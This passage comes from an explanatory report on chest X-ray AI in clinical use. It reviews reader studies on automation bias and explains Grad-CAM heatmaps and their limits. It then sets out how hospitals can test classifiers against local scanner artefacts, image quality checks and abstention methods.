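| Ho and colleagues | 18 radiologists, trainee doctors and radiographers | 125 films, pneumothorax | Real | AUROC 0.61–0.91 by group | AUROC 0.83–0.93 for all advice together | Not separated |
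| Prinster and colleagues, reported by RSNA | 220 physicians | 8 cases, several conditions | Simulated | Not measured | 85–93% | 24–26% |
| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists, 127 other physicians | The same 8 cases | Simulated | Not measured | About 90% and 75% | About 50% and 38% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, false alarms | 5 radiologists | 8 films without cancer | Simulated | 49% | Better than without AI on other films | 14–20% |
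| Bernstein and colleagues, misses | The same 5 | 4 films with cancer | Simulated | 97% | Better than without AI on other films | 67–79% |
| Solomon and colleagues | 69 physicians | 24 films, four conditions | Real | 45% where the AI was right, 24% where it was wrong | 64–69% | 25–27% |
| Yu and colleagues | 140 radiologists | 324 patients, 15 findings | Real | Baseline for the change in error | Error 0.7 points smaller | Error 1.5 to 16.8 points larger |

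### Does experience protect?

Radiology training seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. In Gaube and colleagues' study, 42% of the internal and emergency physicians accepted both pieces of wrong advice, compared with 28% of the radiologists. Solomon and colleagues also describe non-radiologists as relying more on the AI and being more vulnerable to its mistakes, although they had few readings for each group.

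Yu and colleagues found that years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict whether a radiologist would gain or lose from the AI, even in combination. The AI's average effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points more error to 1.4 points less. Gaube and colleagues found that more experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but no factor the researchers measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

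*The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a systematic review, found some studies in which weaker readers gained most from AI, as many people expect, and others in which more experienced readers did. Some of the weaker readers' apparent gain may be a statistical illusion, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of films will probably do better on the same films next time, with or without AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same patients, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used different patients for the two measurements.

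That problem does not explain the results of Ho and colleagues, who grouped readers by job and seniority instead of by their scores. Their junior readers gained more than the senior ones. But junior readers may also lose more when a mostly accurate product is wrong, and the study could not test this.

### When the AI is usually right

Many reader studies find that AI helps on average. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, AI raised the AUROC of 24 physicians from 0.773 to 0.874. They missed fewer abnormalities and raised slightly fewer false alarms (specificity rose from 84.3% to 87.0%). AuntMinnie's *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* reports that radiologists using AI detected four findings, including pneumonia, more accurately and saved time.

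In smaller or less controlled studies, readers also did better with AI. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes eight readers of bedside films whose accuracy improved when they used AI with a structured report form, with novices catching up to the more experienced readers. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, the average score of 111 radiologists rose from 597 on 50 films without AI to 619 on 50 other films with it. Some of that difference could come from the films or from practice.

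EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports a prospective study of four commercial AI tools. Omnicuris (2026) appears to describe the same study, which it calls a crossover trial with 1,861 chest X-rays. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy, and some increased false positives. They saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per case and made most of them more confident. The added confidence is a concern if it makes readers less likely to question a false alarm.

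*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 radiologists with a model that was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the model's predictions did not improve their readings on average, although seeing the patient's clinical history did. The predictions improved readings when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information better. Accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The project probably shares many of its readers with the study by Yu and colleagues, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

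The size of the AI's errors helps to explain how a good model can fail to improve readings. Yu and colleagues' design implies about 215,000 judgements, and the AI was within 20 points of the reference in 176,130 of them. The small gain on those judgements had to offset larger losses on most of the remaining 39,000 or so. Only 371 judgements involved an AI error above 80 points, so moderate errors must have caused most of the losses.

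The balance between the AI's average benefit and its harm therefore depends on the size of its errors as well as their number. An average across a hospital can also hide a fault in one machine. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, 20 of them on a badly calibrated unit. If right advice prevents 30 errors among the other 980 and wrong advice causes 10 extra errors among the 20, the hospital gains 20 correct readings overall. But half of the patients X-rayed on the faulty unit receive a wrong reading they would not have received without the AI.

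## Why do clinicians follow a model that has misread the image?

It is reasonable for clinicians to trust a model that is usually accurate, and a score distorted by an artefact looks like any other. Some clinicians also give the model more weight than its accuracy justifies, which is automation bias. Reasonable trust and automation bias can lead to the same wrong diagnosis, but a remedy for one may do little for the other.

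### What a flag should do to a clinician's estimate

Suppose a clinician has examined a patient, looked at the X-ray and put the chance of pneumonia at 30%. An AI system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% then flags pneumonia. Among 1,000 such patients, 300 have pneumonia, and the system flags 240 of them. It also flags 105 of the 700 who don't have it. So 240 of the 345 flagged patients have pneumonia, and the clinician should raise the estimate to about 70%.

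If an artefact triggers the flag equally often in sick and healthy patients, the flag carries no information and the right figure is still 30%. The general rule uses odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of sick patients flagged ÷ share of healthy patients flagged)

A positive result from the working system multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.80 ÷ 0.15, or 5.3, while one caused by an artefact leaves the odds unchanged. An artefact could also add false alarms while the system still responds somewhat to the lungs.

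| | Flagged, of 300 with pneumonia | Flagged, of 700 without | Chance of pneumonia after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| System works normally | 240 | 105 | 70% |
| Artefact adds many flags | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| Artefact triggers every flag | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The clinician sees the same flag in all three rows. Knowing that such artefacts exist barely helps. If 20 of the 1,000 X-rays come from a faulty machine on which the system flags everyone, the chance of pneumonia after a flag, averaged over all the machines, falls only from 70% to 67%. A clinician who reasons perfectly but doesn't know which machine took the image should therefore still think pneumonia more likely than not. To get back to 30%, they need information about this particular image.

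The calculation assumes that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the clinician's. If a crowded lung base on a bedside film has already made the clinician suspicious, and the system responds to the same whiteness, the flag adds less evidence than the formula suggests. The physicians in Solomon and colleagues' study had difficulty with the same films as the model, so 70% is probably too high for many real patients.

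### How to tell reasonable trust from automation bias

A young patient with no fever or cough might have a 5% chance of pneumonia before the AI gives its result. A flag from a system that is working properly should raise that to about 22%. A clinician who then diagnoses pneumonia has trusted the system too much, whether or not an artefact caused the flag. If the chance was 30% before the flag, the same diagnosis is reasonable given the information available.

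An experiment can separate the two only if it records what clinicians believed beforehand and how accurate they thought the advice was, and few experiments do. The Johns Hopkins team told physicians that its simulated assistant performed about as well as experts, so physicians who followed the assistant's false pneumonia advice may simply have believed the researchers.

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists did not improve when given an accurate model's predictions. Someone who weighs information correctly should do better on average with such predictions, so the radiologists must have combined them with their own judgement imperfectly. But that could mean they trusted the model too little on some films as well as too much on others.

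Researchers can also vary whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a person. If people defer to machines in particular, they should follow wrong advice more often when they think it came from an AI. The label made no such difference in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, so the physicians may have tended to follow plausible advice whatever its source.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, designed a stricter version of this test for 372 Danish general practitioners. The doctors made decisions about written cases of urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. Some saw the signal as an AI prediction and others as the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. The signal was equally accurate in both groups, so any larger change of mind in the AI group cannot be due to a difference in accuracy.

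### Physicians who kept to a wrong classification

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn to distrust a faulty AI system when they see what happens to their patients. In two experiments with 223 physicians, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

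In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was 50. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct answer was 0.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled low sensitivity |
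|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The rating of 51 in the first experiment looks almost perfect, but physicians gave nearly the same rating to a drug that did nothing.

Part of the explanation is that the labels influenced whom physicians treated, and therefore the results they saw. On average, physicians in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. Because the drug worked, about 19 patients in the first group would recover, compared with 14 in the second. A physician who noticed only how many people in each group got better would conclude that the labels were right. To discover the error, the physician had to compare the groups separately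 for treated and untreated patients, but few physicians had many untreated "highly sensitive" patients.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians may have accepted the AI's label by default, then used the drug mainly where they expected it to work. When treatment and recovery are both frequent, physicians can then wrongly conclude that the treatment caused the recovery.

The researchers concede that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Also, with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates could easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance, so a physician who initially had some trust in the labels had limited reason to abandon it.

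That defence works less well for the second experiment. A physician who pooled all 60 patients could have estimated the drug's effect to within roughly 24 points, and ratings of 68 and 47 are much too high. But people also overestimate useless treatments when no AI is involved, so only the gap of about 20 points between the two groups can be attributed to the labels.

Neither experiment included physicians who saw no labels, or physicians who saw the same labels from a human source. The team's 2025 experiments with internet volunteers had the same outcome, although they did not explicitly describe the classification as an AI's. This again suggests people have trouble abandoning a classification, whoever made it. Physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability also had no detectable effect on how often they treated.

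The task involved no images, and hospital doctors rarely get such quick and clear feedback. When the AI wrongly flags pneumonia, the feedback could even mislead them, because a patient without pneumonia may recover after antibiotics anyway, and the doctor may take this as proof that the AI was right.

### How a Grad-CAM saliency map is made

A saliency map might reveal an error that the score cannot. One of the most common methods for producing these maps is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which can be used with convolutional networks such as DenseNet-121.

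1. The network processes the X-ray as usual. From an image of 512 by 512 pixels, its last convolutional layer produces 1,024 small grids of 16 by 16 cells. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.
2. The software calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if the value in a given cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. The score here is the sum that the network calculates before converting it to a probability.
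3. It averages the gradients over all 256 cells of a grid to get one weight for that grid. A large positive weight means that the pattern pushes the score towards pneumonia.
4. It multiplies every grid by its weight, adds the grids together cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero.
5. It enlarges the resulting 16-by-16 grid to the size of the X-ray and displays the values as colours.

The fourth step can be written as

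heat in a cell = max(0, a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + … + a₁₀₂₄A₁₀₂₄)

where each A is the value of one grid in that cell and each a is the grid's weight.

The map is therefore far too coarse to show individual grid lines. On a detector 41 centimetres wide, each cell covers about 2.6 centimetres of the image. Setting negative totals to zero also removes information, so if an artefact raises the score by weakening signs that the lung is healthy, the map may not show this at all.

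### What the map can hide

A simplified map with only four cells shows why heatmaps are poor at revealing a change that affects the whole image. In DenseNet-121, the cell totals (before negative ones become zero) and a constant add up to the score. With a constant of −2.4, a change in sharpening that adds 0.4 to every cell would have this effect:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Total | Predicted chance of pneumonia |
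|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual processing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Extra sharpening | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 55% |

Software often scales each map's colours so that its lowest value is blue and its highest is red. The two maps then look identical, with a red patch at cell 3, although only the second X-ray gets a high score. If cell 3 lies over the base of a lung, the clinician sees a plausible site for pneumonia. Software that scales colours differently might instead show warm colours across the whole second map. A real filter would not raise every cell equally.

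Even an accurate heat map shows where the model found something, but not what it found. Noise, a ghost image and an infiltrate in the same part of the lung can each produce the same red patch. The clinician may treat the patch as independent evidence for the model's score, even though both come from the same calculation.

Experiments with related methods support this concern. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images as a shortcut. They then used four gradient-based methods, though not Grad-CAM, to produce maps for each model, and compared these with an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

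When a model relied on the tag, its maps for tagged hand X-rays had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to the ideal map for such a model, so a user who suspected the tag could confirm it. But the maps also gave false alarms, because similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61 when a model had learned to ignore the tag. All four methods were poor at revealing the blur. The blur affected only the background, so a filter over the whole image would probably be even harder to find.

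Poor image quality can also make the map itself less reliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria detection in blood cells, found that maps became less stable as the researchers degraded the images, even when the models' accuracy stayed high. According to the paper, clinicians may go on trusting such a map because it still looks coherent.

In the 2023 *JAMA* trial, heatmaps barely helped clinicians, even though those for the age-based model highlighted bones instead of the lungs. Jabbour explains in the University of Michigan's account that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician who thinks a heatmap shows where the disease is may dismiss highlighted bones as a display quirk and not realise that the model has ignored the lungs.

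### Can better explanations help?

Clinicians often like heatmaps. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 20 participants rated the usefulness of Grad-CAM heatmaps at three or more out of five, and six rated it lower. One supporter wrote that Grad-CAM made screening for pneumonia easy. Those who rated it lower worried that the explanations could be inaccurate and that the map might bias them.

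*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar methods improved clinicians' opinion of the software more clearly than they improved their decisions. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or named medical concepts were associated with improvements in both, and with better results on automation bias. But Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues call this research methodologically fragile, and they rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias. In Solomon and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, showing clinicians similar cases did not visibly protect them when the model was wrong.

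Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When they saw only the predictions of a model that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4. With a saliency map it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The map made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model.

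The median fell to 2 only when participants had the warning and also saw a concept-based explanation, which measures how much the output depends on a feature defined in advance. A hospital could define "grid lines" as such a feature, but only after someone had thought they might be a problem.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. That would help a developer who has time to study a model across many images. But a clinician usually sees one map for one patient and has no clean version of the model for comparison.

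### Training, warnings and reading the image first

Most clinicians in the *JAMA* trial were unaware of demographic bias in AI, which they could be taught about. Gaube and colleagues propose that clinicians practise on cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses before they use it, though they present this as an open research question. To cover artefacts, the practice cases would have to include images with realistic faults.

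Clinical experience may also help clinicians resist incorrect AI advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which medical students deferred to such advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu, a researcher, explains that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Experts have much less to check when the explanation is a red patch on a lung than when it is a written argument about symptoms.

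The randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning on 72 physicians who had already received AI training. They assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each case. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

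Training alone had evidently left room for improvement, but the trial cannot show how much it achieved because every participant received it. The score also covers all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from cases where the advice was correct.

The traffic light is promising for images with artefacts because it gives clinicians information about the individual case, which an overall accuracy figure does not. An equivalent for X-rays might compare several models or warn of an unusual exposure index. But several models could misread the same artefact in the same way, and their agreement would make the error more convincing.

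Another proposal is to show the AI's result only after the clinician has recorded a diagnosis. In the interview study *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of physicians preferred to complete their own assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question it. Others started from the recommendation. The interviews do not show whether completing the assessment first makes physicians more accurate.

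Looking at the image before seeing the model's advice is probably not enough, since the Johns Hopkins physicians did so and wrong advice still usually misled them. Writing down a diagnosis first might help more, because people may defend a written judgement more firmly than a vague impression, but it could also make them reject good advice.

Reading first also doesn't solve the probability problem. A clinician who writes down a 30% chance of pneumonia and then sees a flag should still move to about 70% unless something marks the image as unusual. The written first readings could help the hospital find such images, though. If the AI suddenly starts disagreeing with clinicians much more often on one machine than on the others, the hospital has a reason to inspect that machine.

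## How should these systems be tested against real acquisition conditions?

A hospital needs to know how an AI system performs on each kind of faulty image its own machines produce, and how its clinicians use the results. An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance on a particular fault, because a fault that affects one image in twenty barely changes the average. It also doesn't measure how clinicians respond. A fuller test starts with a list of the hospital's image faults, then runs the system on consecutive images and breaks down the results by fault. The next step is to compare the system's results on the same image with and without a fault, and the last is an experiment on how clinicians use those results.

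### Listing the faults

Before collecting images, someone has to list the imaging problems that occur locally. Medical physicists have calibration records and test images, radiographers know which films they had to repeat, and engineers know when they replaced a detector or updated the software. The list should also include ordinary differences between machines, such as the manufacturer's image processing.

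Searching radiologists' reports is quicker, but it only finds faults that a radiologist noticed. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (*The Challenge Dataset*, 2022) built a test set of 410 chest X-rays for a community hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They searched the reports for terms such as "suboptimal", "clothing" and "motion" to find poor-quality films. Such a search would probably have missed the grid lines at the Texas cancer hospital, because no radiologist there complained about them for almost ten months.

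The information stored with each image is also unreliable. Selby and colleagues found that a standard description field named the projection in only 56.5% of 22,274 files. In 2.9% of the files that did name it, the field would have labelled a side view as a frontal one. A tester who sorts images by these fields should therefore check a sample by eye.

### Running the system on consecutive images

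The hospital runs the system on every chest X-ray from a set period, including the blurred, tilted and under-exposed ones that most product tests leave out. This shows how common each fault is and how well the system performs on the hospital's ordinary mix of films, which a list of faults can't show. When a film is too poor to read, a repeat film, a CT scan or the later course of the illness may still reveal the correct diagnosis. If none of them does, the tester can at least record whether the system gave an answer anyway.

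Accuracy on even a modest local sample can fall well below a developer's figures. Sanayei and colleagues tested a product that looks for any of ten kinds of abnormality. Its developer reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%, but on the hospital's 250 most recent back-to-front films, sensitivity was 75.2% and specificity 82.9%. Part of the gap could come from a different reference standard, since the team used radiologists' reports as the correct answers. The sample contained no portable films.

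### Breaking down the results

Suppose a system has a specificity of 90% on clean images and 40% on the 5% of images with a certain artefact. A sample of 1,860 consecutive images from patients without pneumonia would look roughly like this:

| | Images | Correctly cleared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,767 | 1,590 (90%) | 177 |
| With the artefact | 93 | 37 (40%) | 56 |
| All | 1,860 | 1,627 (87.5%) | 233 |

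The overall figure of 87.5% is close to the 90% for clean images. But affected images, which make up one in twenty, account for about a quarter of the false alarms, and most patients with such an image get a false alarm.

The tester should break results down by machine, by projection and by artefact, because each breakdown can reveal a failure that the others hide. If the artefact comes from one bad detector, the figure for that machine will stand out. If it appears on under-exposed films from every machine, the figure for each machine will be about 87.5%, and only the breakdown by artefact will reveal the problem. The breakdown by projection separates portable from standing films, which helps show whether an apparent machine fault is really the usual difficulty with bedside films.

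The sample of 1,860 comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage:

images needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

With p at 0.4 and a margin of 10 percentage points (0.1), the formula gives a sample of about 93 affected images from patients without pneumonia. If 5% of images have the artefact, the hospital would need about 1,860 images from patients without pneumonia to find that many. If one patient in five has pneumonia, it would need about 2,325 images in all.

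Detecting a serious problem takes fewer images than measuring its size. At the same 5% rate, 400 consecutive pneumonia-free images would contain about 20 affected ones. If the system clears only eight of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity on affected images runs from about 19% to 64%. This interval is too wide to give a useful estimate, but all of it is well below 90%.

A tester who knows where the artefact occurs can use even fewer films. If it affects half the films from one machine, 186 pneumonia-free films from that machine should include the 93 affected ones needed. The tester can then calculate the hospital-wide figure by weighting the result for affected films at 5% and the result for clean films at 95%.

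Sanayei and colleagues calculated how many images they would need to show that a system with an expected accuracy of 95% stays above a chosen minimum. For ordinary films they set the minimum at 85%, which required 68 normal and 68 abnormal films. For poor-quality films they set it at 60%, because they argued that people could easily report such films as unreliable, and this required only ten of each. That argument is weak for faint faults, which clinicians often fail to notice.

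The team eventually used 20 normal and 20 abnormal poor-quality films. Specificity on these was 75.0% (confidence interval 50.9% to 91.3%), compared with 82.9% on the ordinary sample. The interval is so wide that poor quality may have reduced specificity badly or not at all. For the other difficult categories, such as chest drains, the team collected only abnormal films, because the hospital wanted the software for triage and cared most about missed disease. A test for false detections of pneumonia instead needs many affected films from patients without pneumonia.

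Someone should also look at the individual mistakes, because a breakdown covers only the categories that the tester thought of. A radiologist in the Ontario team did this and found that the product and three research models tested for comparison had all wrongly called one film abnormal, which was taken when the patient had not breathed in fully. One of the research models reported an airspace opacity. All four systems also missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency.

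### Comparing the same image with and without the artefact

Breaking down results by artefact can show that a system does badly on affected films, but not that the artefact is the cause. Films with grain or blur may come from sicker patients, who are harder to diagnose anyway. Comparing two versions of the same image, with and without the artefact, rules out this explanation.

Testing with paired films also takes fewer patients. Suppose a system clears 18 of 20 pneumonia-free films, but only eight of them after the tester adds grid lines. Ten films have become false alarms and none has changed in the other direction. If the grid lines had no systematic effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this one-sided would occur only about once in 500 tests.

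Some real pairs already exist because radiographers repeat spoiled films minutes later, although the patient will have moved and taken another breath. A hospital that keeps the raw detector data can make an exact pair by processing the same exposure with the old and new software settings. Hospitals should not give patients extra radiation just to test an AI system.

Synthetic artefacts are cheaper than real ones, and the tester can vary their strength. By adding grain in small steps, the tester can find the level at which the system starts to fail and compare it with the level on the hospital's own films.

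Test results depend heavily on how the software prepares an image before the model analyses it. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* compared AI models trained with four preparation methods to detect lung abnormalities in general. At one level of added noise, the AUROC was 0.80 with the paper's own method, 0.63 and 0.56 with two methods that adjust contrast, and 0.50, no better than guessing, with unsharp masking. At one level of extra sharpness, it was 0.96 with the paper's own method and 0.55 with unsharp masking. Testers of a commercial product should therefore run each altered image through the complete software, not only the model.

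An image edited to simulate a scanner fault may not resemble the real fault. On an under-exposed film, for example, the grain is usually worst behind the heart and spine, where the fewest X-rays reach the detector. Adding grain evenly to a finished image does not reproduce this pattern, or the way the processing software would have amplified it. It is better to add the fault to the raw data and then check that a few real affected films change the system's scores in a similar way. Without that check, passing a test on synthetic images is only weak evidence that the system can handle the real fault, though failing one is still a useful warning.

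Current UK device regulations do not define whether or how manufacturers can use synthetic data as evidence of compliance, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) from the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator. The AI Airlock is the MHRA's scheme for working through such questions with manufacturers, and one of its projects used a language model to write 4,000 synthetic radiology reports. The regulator warned that when one AI evaluates another's output, the two may reinforce each other's errors. Artefact tests carry a similar risk if a developer uses the same noise formula to train a model and to test it.

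### Adding clinicians

A false alarm from the software does not always become a false diagnosis. Clinicians might notice the grid lines and ignore the score, or they might misread the film even without AI. To separate these possibilities, researchers need four conditions, with the artefact present or absent and the AI's output shown or hidden. The output should be what the real system produces for that image. Every clinician should work in all four conditions but see each patient only once, so researchers should rotate patients between conditions from one clinician to the next.

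The invented figures below show clinicians' specificity for pneumonia in such an experiment.

| | AI hidden | AI shown | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 80% | 84% | +4 points |
| Image with artefact | 76% | 60% | −16 points |

If the researchers compared only the two results with AI shown, they would see clinicians' accuracy fall by 24 points and might blame the software for all of it. With the AI hidden, the artefact alone lowers accuracy by 4 points. The other 20 points are the difference between the AI's effect on accuracy with clean images and its effect with affected ones.

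A hundred clinicians who each read eight pneumonia-free patients would provide 200 readings per condition. The 20-point difference would then have a margin of error of at least 12 points. The true margin would be wider because readings by the same clinician or of the same patient tend to be similar. The experiment also needs patients who do have pneumonia. Otherwise, clinicians who became too suspicious of every positive result would appear to have improved.

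### What each part costs

Editing a few dozen stored images is the easiest part of the test and can come first. Collecting images with real faults takes longer. Sanayei and colleagues estimated that their hospital, which handles about 40,000 studies a year, could gather over 80% of the 410 images during six months of routine work and 96% within a year. The rest, which included some of the poor-quality films, would require three years of data. Sites with fewer patients would need more time to collect examples of rare faults.

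Establishing the correct diagnoses is the most time-consuming part of the consecutive sample. A hospital that takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year produces 2,325 in about three weeks. If a radiologist needs five minutes to check each patient's records and later scans, this takes about 190 hours. A hospital that can't spare the time could check only the films that the AI flags. That would show what share of the alarms are false on each machine, but it would not find infections that the AI missed.

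Clinicians' time may not be the largest cost. The 2025 survey by Jabbour and colleagues offered each participant a $50 gift card for about 20 minutes' work, which would come to about $13,000 for 259 participants. Preparing the cases and checking the diagnoses also requires experts. It makes sense to limit the clinician experiment to artefacts that hospitals encounter and that change the AI's output. Manufacturers or groups of hospitals could share that experiment, but each hospital needs its own list of faults and breakdown by machine.

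### Checking images as they arrive

Tests before purchase cannot cover a scanner's detector that fails two years later. One partial safeguard is software that checks each image before the AI reads it. An example is AutoQC, a free tool from the AIX-COVNET research collaboration, which Selby and colleagues developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries.

AutoQC caught 34.0% of poor-quality images, with a specificity of 96.7%. If 50 of a hospital's 1,000 films were poor, a tool with these rates would catch 17 and miss 33, and would wrongly flag about 31 of the 950 good films.

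When the team excluded films with scratches, missing pixels or similar flaws, sensitivity rose to 100% (95% confidence interval 97–100%). The tool identified excessive sharpness, low contrast, blurring and large blank borders. It might therefore catch a bad processing update but miss a failing detector. Monthly test images with no patient in the beam could help reveal detector faults.

Software that checks images can also introduce errors. AutoQC paints over printed text so that models can't use it as a shortcut, but on 0.47% of films it also painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on the patient's clothing. It takes about 17 seconds per image on 100 processors and a graphics card. Selby and colleagues built it to clean up research collections and have not yet shown how well it works as a live filter in a hospital.

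Other tools score higher on simpler tasks. In *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for the Classification of Suboptimal Chest Radiographs*, two models separated optimal from suboptimal films with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.95. They do not identify the fault, so a radiographer would not learn whether to reposition the patient or change the exposure. A film can also look good to a person and still cause a model to make errors, for instance because of the manufacturer's image processing. A checker trained on people's quality ratings would probably pass such a film.

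### Letting the model abstain

A model can also withhold its answer when it is unsure. One common measure of doubt is entropy, which the software calculates from the predicted probability p:

entropy = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Entropy peaks at 0.69 when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The model abstains when entropy exceeds a threshold that the developer chooses.

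Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, tested this on four findings. The closest to pneumonia was consolidation:

| Image collection | Entropy threshold | Withheld | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 0.63 | 25.1% | 0.807 | 0.809 |
| NIH | 0.65 | 43.0% | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.69 | 1.7% | 0.829 | 0.830 |

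A threshold of 0.65 means withholding predictions between about 35% and 65%. On the NIH images, this removed over two-fifths of the predictions, and the remaining ones were worse overall than the full set. Aperstein and colleagues attribute the NIH results to differences between the image collections. In a separate comparison that combined results, average AUROC for the four findings rose from 0.79 to 0.83, so a hospital that saw only the average would miss the fall for consolidation from 0.87 to 0.77.

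A later version of the work reports better results. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, reports that balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose by 0.07 to 0.09 when the model withheld 30% of its predictions on the NIH images. Ecosyste.ms' *cxr-selective-rejection*, a listing of the project's code, gives the range as 0.04 to 0.09. Both describe improvements for all four findings, including on collections the model had not trained on, but someone still has to read the withheld 30% without the AI's help.

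*SpatialUQ (2026)* reports another method that missed most errors. Referring the most doubtful 4.3% of NIH test images (1,091 images) caught 640 model failures. About 59% of the referrals were justified, but they caught only a tenth of all failures. Referring 30% of the images raised the AUROC for the rest by less than 0.01, from a baseline of 0.808.

Artefacts are a particular problem for abstention because they can make a model confidently wrong. If grid lines push the predicted chance of pneumonia from 20% to 95%, entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.20, so the model is less likely to abstain. The *SpatialUQ* paper advises against relying on its measure when images differ severely from the training data, which could well happen with a new detector fault.

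*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift (2026)* notes that methods designed to recognise unfamiliar images may confuse a difficult but familiar case with an unfamiliar one. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of possible diagnoses that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. That guarantee depends on new images resembling the ones the developer used to set it up, so it may not hold after a change of scanner.

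Even nearly perfect abstention did not fully protect clinicians. In the 2025 survey, Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to make the software withhold every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones (about 11% of those withheld), which is better than any real system could do. Clinicians who saw a message in place of the wrong predictions still missed necessary treatment more often than clinicians working alone.

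Clinicians who saw the message had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was healthy, but Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it that way, or that the diagnoses the software did display may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used decision-support software in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to compare the groups formally, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. A message such as "possible detector fault, please repeat the film" might work better than a general deferral, but the survey did not test a message of that kind.

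### Watching for changes after a machine or software update

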